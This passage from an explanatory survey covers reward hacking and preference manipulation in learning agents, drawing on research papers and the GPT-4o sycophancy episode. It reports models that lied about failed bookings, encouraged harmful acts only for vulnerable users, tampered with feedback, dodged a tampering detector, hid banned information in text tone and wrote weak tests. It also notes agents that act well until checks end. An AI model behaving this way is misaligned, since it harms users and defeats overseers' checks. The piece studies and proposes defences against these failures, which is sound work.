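| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking anyone | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, equally likely and independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

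The second row is the most worrying for a deployed agent. Until the agent asks someone, it treats each goal as 50% likely, and half of the banker's reward is worth more than all of the doctor's. It therefore avoids asking, even though it could already predict the answer.

The fix requires somebody to decide in advance whose answer counts, and to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process which people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. Owners of a continually learning agent will want to modify its goal, if only because their priorities change. The default also becomes harder to estimate over time. After an agent has planned a city's deliveries for three years, nobody can say with much confidence what customers would have wanted without it.

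### People whose preferences the agent changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can also change what a person wants, whereas the parents' answers were fixed before the child asked. The person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a reward function $R_\theta$ for each state. The agent's actions can move the person from one state to another.

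In one of their examples, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first he dislikes this, and it earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, the total over $H$ steps is

$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2),$$

so influencing Bob pays from the third step onwards. For an endless task with discounting, it pays whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

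Collecting new labels would make this problem worse, although it is the usual remedy when a goal changes for reasons the agent didn't cause. Bob would accurately label conspiracy theories as what he now wants, and the agent would learn to keep showing them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. Several use a policy of inaction, $\pi_0$, to represent how the person would have changed without the agent.

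| Objective | What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$, each step judged by the person at that moment | Pays the agent for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$, every step judged by the person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even with one step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)$, every step judged by the person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or leave the later person miserable |
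| Natural shifts | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided preferences evolve as they would under $\pi_0$ | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$ for the present step only | Still rewards immediate influence, and limits what the agent can do |
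| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t)$ for one chosen state $\theta^*$ | Somebody must choose $\theta^*$, and the agent may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible $R_\theta$ rates at least as high as $\pi_0$, with no further improvement that all would accept | May permit only inaction, as it does with Bob |

An agent that maximises a person's initial reward gains nothing directly from changing that person's preferences, but its influence can still be harmful. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his preferences, the agent's best policy is to keep him one. Maximising initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that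 maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though his later preferences rate that life at −10 per step.

Changing the horizon does not solve the problem either. A short horizon can rule out slow manipulation, but it encourages clickbait, which eventually loses trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon can make it optimal to change the person. Carroll and colleagues prove this for real-time reward in simple problems where the agent can change a person once and irreversibly. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. An agent that maximises average reward on an endless stream has an infinite horizon, and the person's initial objection does not affect the average.

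The mathematics does not determine which influence is wrong, because the same numbers could also describe a teacher whose pupil dislikes a subject at first and later loves it. Better measurement would not remove this difficulty, since Carroll and colleagues already assume that the designer knows every reward function and how the agent affects it. ParetoUD seems the most defensible choice for an agent that could do serious harm, though it may rule out the whole product.

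### Training on simulated users

These incentives matter only if training produces agents that exploit them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest model and trained it on the most positive and most negative ones. The conversations began from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

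- Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes encouragement. The model learned to encourage it.
- Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Advice: the user is unsure about a harmful action and will enjoy it in the short term. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Politics: the user reveals an opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

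These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from the Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This makes the behaviour hard to find. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

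Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

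The experiment shows that an agent can learn bad behaviour even if only a tiny minority of users reward it, but it cannot show how many real people would, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. Most of the manipulation took place in conversations of only one or two exchanges. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to produce more harm, so the experiments do not test the slow influence that most worries Carroll and colleagues.

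### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

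OpenAI's checks before release had looked good. A small group of users who tried the model liked it, but the company judged their reaction partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' positive reactions more weight than the testers' doubts. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. The restoration took about a day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

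OpenAI's update is the best evidence that ratings from real users can favour the wrong behaviour, although it included several changes and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The result can be explained by people already liking agreement, so it is not evidence that the model changed what they wanted. Silver and Sutton's proposal to adjust rewards by user satisfaction would face the same problem. So would an agent rewarded for user engagement, which Behdin and colleagues list among the signals that deployed agents keep receiving. Cursor Tab's suggestions leave less room for flattery because they are only a few lines of code.

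By 2026, researchers had built systems that learn from users without a separate release for each update. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes one that serves users, judges responses and trains at the same time. The paper warns that users could poison the model with misleading corrections or malicious instructions, and calls for stronger filtering of training data. Williams and colleagues' booking experiment suggests that filtering alone would not be enough.

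### Approval of actions the agent did not take

One remedy is to separate the action that affects the feedback from the action being evaluated. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this with approval, a supervisor's judgement of an action's long-term merit. The agent maximises approval one step at a time, as in TAMER.

At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to rate the second. Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. With ordinary approval, the supervisor rates the action the agent carries out, so working gets 1 and pressing gets 10. If the rated action is instead drawn separately and the agent presses the button half the time, ratings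 average 6 for working and 5 for pressing. The button raises both averages by 5, so working is still rated 1 higher.

The proof for policy gradients is short. Write $k$ for the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's honest approval and $c$ for the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \ln \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \ln \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

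The term with $c$ vanishes because $c$ is independent of $k$ and the average of $\nabla \ln \pi(k \mid s)$ is zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. The program stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
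| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards it cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching to short-sighted approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed most of the remaining problem. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed.

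Decoupling places heavy demands on supervisors, who must accurately judge actions whose results they never see. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network trained on the true reward, and most agents trained for about 100 million steps. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the rating of every action equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise approval specifically for themselves. Showing Bob conspiracy theories is such an action, because afterwards he approves of conspiracy theories but not of everything else. Decoupling is therefore better at preventing tampering with ratings than at preventing manipulation of the person who gives them.

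### Foresight from an overseer

The blocks in that experiment were already there for the agent to push. A more patient agent might spend many steps creating an opportunity to tamper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to remove the incentive for such plans. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Where an ordinary agent maximises its return, a MONA agent maximises only

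$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks that each step is worthwhile.

In one experiment, a version of Gemini first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The designers rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. MONA training used the same rewards but didn't credit the test-writing step for reward the program earned later. It led to lower measured reward but better programs.

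In another test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

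The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour that takes a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected answers.

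Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance. They give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts at the time but later proved brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, they advised developers to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA, which they intended for much more capable systems.

### Goals that take months

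Neither remedy would have prevented the manipulation in the GPT-4o update. A flattering answer gets a thumbs up immediately, so a short horizon does not remove the incentive to flatter. Asking users to rate a separate answer wouldn't help much either, because they have to read an answer to rate it, and the flattery affects them as they read.

The remedies are more relevant to an agent that works towards a goal for months, because it has time to prepare its own feedback. But both transfer the planning to the overseer. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes about 263,000 in six months, far too many for a person to judge carefully. A model could supply most of the approval, but it would be a learned reward model with the usual problems of drift. The overseer could instead approve one plan a day, about 180 in all, but the agent would then have a day within each step to do something the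 overseer didn't foresee.

The ban on using outcomes would also be hard to maintain over a long stream, because overseers learn from experience and will approve more of whatever seemed to work last month. If that success came from a trick they didn't notice, their approval will start to reward the trick, even though nobody scored any action by its own result.

Approval therefore works best for long tasks that people already know how to do and can check in stages, such as renovating a building. It is a poor fit for Silver and Sutton's agents because they are meant to go beyond what experts can judge in advance. In a small grid world, Farquhar and colleagues found that giving an agent a somewhat longer horizon improved performance without causing reward hacking, up to a point. A designer could try this with Silver and Sutton's agents, but nobody can know beforehand where that point lies for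 an agent whose abilities keep growing.

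## Testing a reward during training and repairing it

Penalties, short horizons and careful supervision make it less likely that an agent will exploit its reward, but a team still has to find out when a reward has gone wrong. Some checks take annotators a few minutes, while the most demanding requires training a new agent. It makes sense to start with the quick checks and repeat them often.

### Fresh human judgements

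Consider an invented example. A robot packs parcels in a warehouse and never stops learning, and its reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons. Every month, its team picks 200 random pairs of recent clips, asks annotators which clip in each pair is better, and counts how often the reward model predicted their answer. In March the model gets 170 pairs right, or 85%. In April it gets 140 right, or 70%. The standard error of the difference is

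$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.041,$$

so the fall of 0.15 is about 3.7 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

This calculation treats the 200 pairs as independent, but clips from the same shift resemble each other. If the pairs contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, the gap shrinks to 1.8 standard errors. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A team that checks every week and investigates every fall of two standard errors can expect about one false alarm a year. With a threshold of three standard errors, it would expect one every 14 years but take longer to notice a real fault.

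Agreement can also fall when nothing is wrong with the reward model, because the robot's clips become more alike and harder to rank as it improves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 85% agreement corresponds to a difference of 1.73 in total reward between two clips, and 70% to a difference of 0.85. If the typical difference halves, even a perfect reward model would drop from 85% agreement to about 70%. The team can test for this by comparing the reward model's accuracy with its confidence, which is the average probability it assigns to the clip it ranks higher. The reward model is working properly if both are 70%, but if its confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 70%, something else has changed.

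### Drift or different annotators

Suppose the model was overconfident in April, and the company also switched to a new group of annotators that month. To separate the effect of the new annotators from the effect of the new clips, the team can ask both groups to judge clips from both months. The table shows how often the reward model would agree with each group in three invented cases.

| Cause | Original annotators, March clips | Original annotators, April clips | New annotators, March clips | New annotators, April clips |
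|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has reached new states | 85% | 71% | 84% | 70% |
| The new annotators judge differently | 85% | 84% | 71% | 70% |
| The goal has changed for everyone | 71% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The April check filled in only the last column, which is the same in all three cases. Filling in the other three takes 600 more judgements, which the company can collect only if it can still reach some of the original annotators. A team could prepare for this by having the same small group judge clips every month, regardless of who does the rest of the labelling. It would help if the group did not use the product, since an agent may change what its users want.

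If the new annotators do judge differently, they may be careless or they may have different standards. Asking them to repeat some of their own comparisons helps to distinguish the two. Suppose the reward model matches the ideal answer 90% of the time. If carelessness alone caused agreement to fall from 85% to 70%, the annotators' error rate would have to rise from about 6% to 25%. They would then give the same answer twice only 63% of the time, compared with 88% before. Annotators with different standards would still answer consistently. If the standards do differ, the company has to decide whose the reward should follow. The old answers aren't necessarily the correct ones, since the new group may have received better instructions.

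### The highest rewards and independent measures

Random pairs of clips seldom contain a rare exploit, so the team should also watch the clips with the highest predicted reward, where the reward model is likely to be least reliable. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that a reward model for language models predicted people's choices less accurately for answers it scored more highly.

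The next check is to compare predicted reward with measures that don't contribute to it, such as breakages and returned parcels. If predicted reward rises for several weeks while breakages also rise, the robot is probably exploiting its reward. Plotting predicted reward over time is difficult because each retrained reward model may use a different scale. If the program rescales every version to a mean of zero, the plot will stay flat whatever the robot does. The team can avoid this by keeping a fixed set of old clips, scoring them with every version and reporting how far current behaviour scores above or below them.

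### Comparing two reward functions

All these checks depend on how the agent currently behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives an example of what such checks can miss. The user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the state the user likes least.

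To find such errors, Gleave and colleagues compare the reward functions themselves. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because two rewards can look very different and still favour the same policies, for instance if one is twice the other or includes a potential-based bonus. Their measure, EPIC, first puts each reward $R$ into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

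where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. The added terms cancel any potential. Suppose there are two states, with potentials of 10 and 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The bonus for moving from the first state to the second is −10. The average bonus is −5.5 for moves out of the first state, 4.5 for moves out of the second and −0.5 overall, so the standard form is

$$-10 + 0.9 \times 4.5 + 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.$$

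EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret if the transitions cover what the best policies for both rewards do, but the bound is loose. A distance of 0.01 requires a correlation of 0.9998. Yet at a discount factor of 0.99, with perfect coverage and rewards of typical size 1, that distance guarantees only that the regret is at most 16. For comparison, a constant reward of 1 would give a return of 100.

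One test of EPIC used a maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. One of the rewards, Mirage, equals the true reward everywhere except near a spot far from the usual route, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one, measured on three kinds of behaviour, and the true return of new agents trained on it. Agents trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

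| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | True return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

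For the learned rewards, a small distance predicted good results, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Mirage looked almost perfect on expert behaviour because experts never go near the spot. An agent that has become good at its task produces the same kind of narrow record, so a team should add older and more varied behaviour to the transitions it uses.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures with stronger guarantees than EPIC's. One version replaces each reward with the advantage of every action under some fixed policy, scales the result to a standard size and measures the distance between the two results. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst regret from switching to any policy that scores higher under the second reward. EPIC limits regret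 only relative to the size of the rewards, which may be large compared with the difference between the best and worst policies. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for this version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC.

STARC and EPIC also handle a changing world differently. Suppose the packing robot drops one parcel in ten. A reward of −10 for each drop and a reward of −1 for each attempt have the same average, so STARC counts them as equivalent. If the gripper wears and the robot drops one parcel in five, the first reward averages −2 and the second still averages −1, so STARC would have to be computed again. EPIC treats the two rewards as different from the start because it ignores how likely each outcome is. But it therefore also compares rewards on impossible transitions, such as a parcel jumping across the warehouse.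 Wulfe and colleagues warn in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions so unlike its training data.

Estimates of the distance between rewards are also noisy outside small environments. With a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues' method ranked five rewards correctly but gave a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two equivalent ones. A team could use such estimates to rank rewards, but not to prove that a reward is safe.

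Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods or on different data, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the models learned from the same annotators. For a continually learning agent, the most practical use of the distance between reward models is probably to compare each new model with the one it replaces. A large distance doesn't show which model is better, but it gives the team a reason to investigate before switching.

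### Training a new agent from scratch

The most direct test of a reward model is to freeze it and train a new agent on it from scratch. Three of the Atari reward models failed this test. McKinney and colleagues studied it systematically. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, because it supplies the clips, and the new agent the relearner. They used a program to label the clips according to the true reward, so they could measure exactly how well both agents did.

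In one experiment, the agent controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, but the amount of sampler training varied, up to 8 million steps. For each amount, McKinney and colleagues trained ten reward models and five relearners on each model. Samplers that trained longer did better, but the relearners trained on their reward models did worse.

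They think this is because of the clips. A sampler trained for 8 million steps runs well for most of its training, so nearly all its clips show fast running. With 1 million steps, the clips are spread more evenly between bad and good. A relearner starts out flailing, so the reward model has to rank slightly better flailing above worse flailing. The reward model trained on clips from the 8-million-step sampler had few examples of this, even though it had just as many labels.

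The design of the reward model also mattered. In a grid world with two rooms, the agent got reward for staying in the inner room, and the samplers rarely left it. With a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The single networks sometimes gave high rewards to squares in the outer room, where they had few labels, and relearners went there. Averaging reduced these errors because the five networks rarely made the same one. It hardly changed the samplers' results, so a team that looked only at the samplers would have seen no reason to use five networks.

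The maze experiment is an even clearer example. Agents that trained alongside the two rewards learned from demonstrations achieved returns of −5.4 and −5.1, as good as those of agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the same two rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

An agent that trains alongside a reward model learns from successive versions of it. Early versions train the agent to avoid the mistakes it makes early on, and it keeps avoiding them even if later versions no longer penalise them. The final version only has to be accurate in the states the agent still visits. Good behaviour is therefore evidence about the whole history of training rather than the current reward model.

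McKinney and colleagues used simple tasks and simulated labels, and they did not find the effect in every case. In a smaller grid world, relearners did not get worse when the sampler trained for longer, even though the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. The two tests can give different results, so it is worth running both, even when a reward passes one.

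### When the stream cannot be replayed

A continually learning agent keeps needing its reward, so the retraining test matters even if nobody plans to train a second agent. If the warehouse installs a new conveyor belt, the packing robot has to relearn part of its job from the current reward model, and the test is a rough rehearsal for this. McKinney and colleagues concede that a team that needs only a passable policy for one fixed environment can keep the sampler and throw the reward away.

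The test cannot be run fairly on a single stream. In a simulator, the sampler and the relearner start from the same state, but in the warehouse, a new robot would start in a building that the first has already rearranged. It would also break parcels while it learned. With no true reward to measure it by, we would have to rely on annotators and breakage counts.

The team could train the new agent in a simulator, but this tests the reward only in situations that the simulator includes. It could train the agent on recorded experience, but the recordings leave out unvisited states, which is where McKinney and colleagues' relearners went wrong. Or it could give a spare robot a small area and cheap parcels. This is the most realistic option, but if an exploit would take the main robot months to find, the spare may need months too. If the new agent finds an exploit in any of these tests, the reward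 model has a fault that the main robot might also find. If it doesn't, the team has learned only that this agent didn't find one in the time it had.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

When a check fails, the team doesn't have to start again with an empty reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the original hand-written reward and learn a correction for it, a method they call Preference-Based Reward Repair:

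$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, runs both this policy and a reference policy, and asks which of their trajectories are better. It then refits $g$ to all the comparisons so far by minimising

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy right}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right].$$

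Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory $\tau$. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons. The second penalizes any correction to pairs that the original reward ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that the original reward ranks incorrectly, and penalizes changes to the reward of the better trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one.

Suppose the original reward gives 10 to an exploit, 7 to a good behaviour that the agent has never tried and 4 to the reference policy, and people prefer the reference policy to the exploit. Raising the reference policy's reward to 11 would fit this preference, but the agent would then just copy the reference policy. Lowering the exploit's reward to 3 also fits and leaves the untried behaviour with the highest reward, so the agent tries it next. The method assumes that the original reward is too high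 for bad behaviour more often than it is too low for good behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken the last two terms as comparisons accumulate, so that the correction can still recover if this assumption is wrong.

The method was tested on four tasks with known faults. The program compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, so the number of comparisons is a square.

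| Task | Fault in the original reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates governments' real strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Imitates a few expert demonstrations | 1,521 |
| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Imitates a few demonstrations of ordinary driving | 361 |
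| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

After two rounds, repair produced better policies than every alternative on three of the tasks, and on traffic it matched a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. Its final policies beat the reference policy on all four tasks. Over nine runs per task, no alternative did significantly better than repair at any point after the first round. Learning from comparisons alone was unstable. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, that method had learned to reward the agent for standing at a tomato, so the agent stayed at one plant and left the others dry.

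The original reward needs to be partly right for repair to work. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a random network as the original reward in the tomato task, repair did not lead to good performance. A random reference policy did little harm, because the comparisons only need behavior that differs from the agent's current behavior. A program labeled all the comparisons using the true reward. At a minute per comparison, people would have needed 104 hours to label one round of the pandemic task.

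In the retraining test, new policies trained on the repaired rewards performed nearly as well as possible on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks. When training ran longer than in the repair rounds, performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when training went on much longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during repair.

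An agent that never stops learning cannot follow that advice, so its team would have to treat each repair as temporary and keep making comparisons. The insulin policies trained for about 1.5 million steps per round, which would take 17 days for an agent acting once a second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference. But their proof assumes error-free judgements and a common starting state, and a continually learning agent's policy may never stop changing.

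### What to do after a failed check

Collecting more labels is the mildest response, and it suits a reward model that is wrong about new states. The agent keeps working with the fault while the labels are collected. If a packing robot handles 5,000 parcels a day and the fault breaks 1% of them, 100 parcels will break during two days of labelling, which may well be cheaper than stopping the line. If the fault could injure someone, it isn't acceptable to keep the robot running while collecting labels.

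Repair suits a reward that is mostly right but has a specific loophole. On a real machine, it requires running the reference policy long enough to compare it with the agent's, so the company has to accept worse packing for a while. Some comparisons will also reflect where each policy started, as with the delivery van's fast and gentle runs.

Pausing learning freezes the current policy. It is quick and easy to reverse, and it prevents a developing exploit from getting worse while the team investigates. But a robot that has already learned the exploit will keep using it, and a frozen policy gradually becomes outdated as the world changes. If the current behaviour is harmful, the team has to stop the robot or switch to a simpler controller, which they must have kept in working order.

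A rollback restores an earlier version of the agent. The team has to find a version from before the fault, which may be much older than the first failed check, so it needs regular saved copies and enough stored clips to work out when the fault began. It also has to restore or correct everything else the fault has affected, including the agent's value estimates and the rewards in its replay buffer. Even then, the old reward model probably contains the same loophole, and the robot will find it again unless somebody closes it. The robot also loses anything useful it has learned since that version was saved.

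All four responses work only if the checks reveal the fault in time, which becomes doubtful if an agent can predict the checks and behave well until they are over. The responses also change only the agent and its reward. Restoring old weights does not repair a broken machine, heal an injured worker or bring back customers who have left. A recommendation system restored to last month's version would still serve people whose tastes the newer version had changed.
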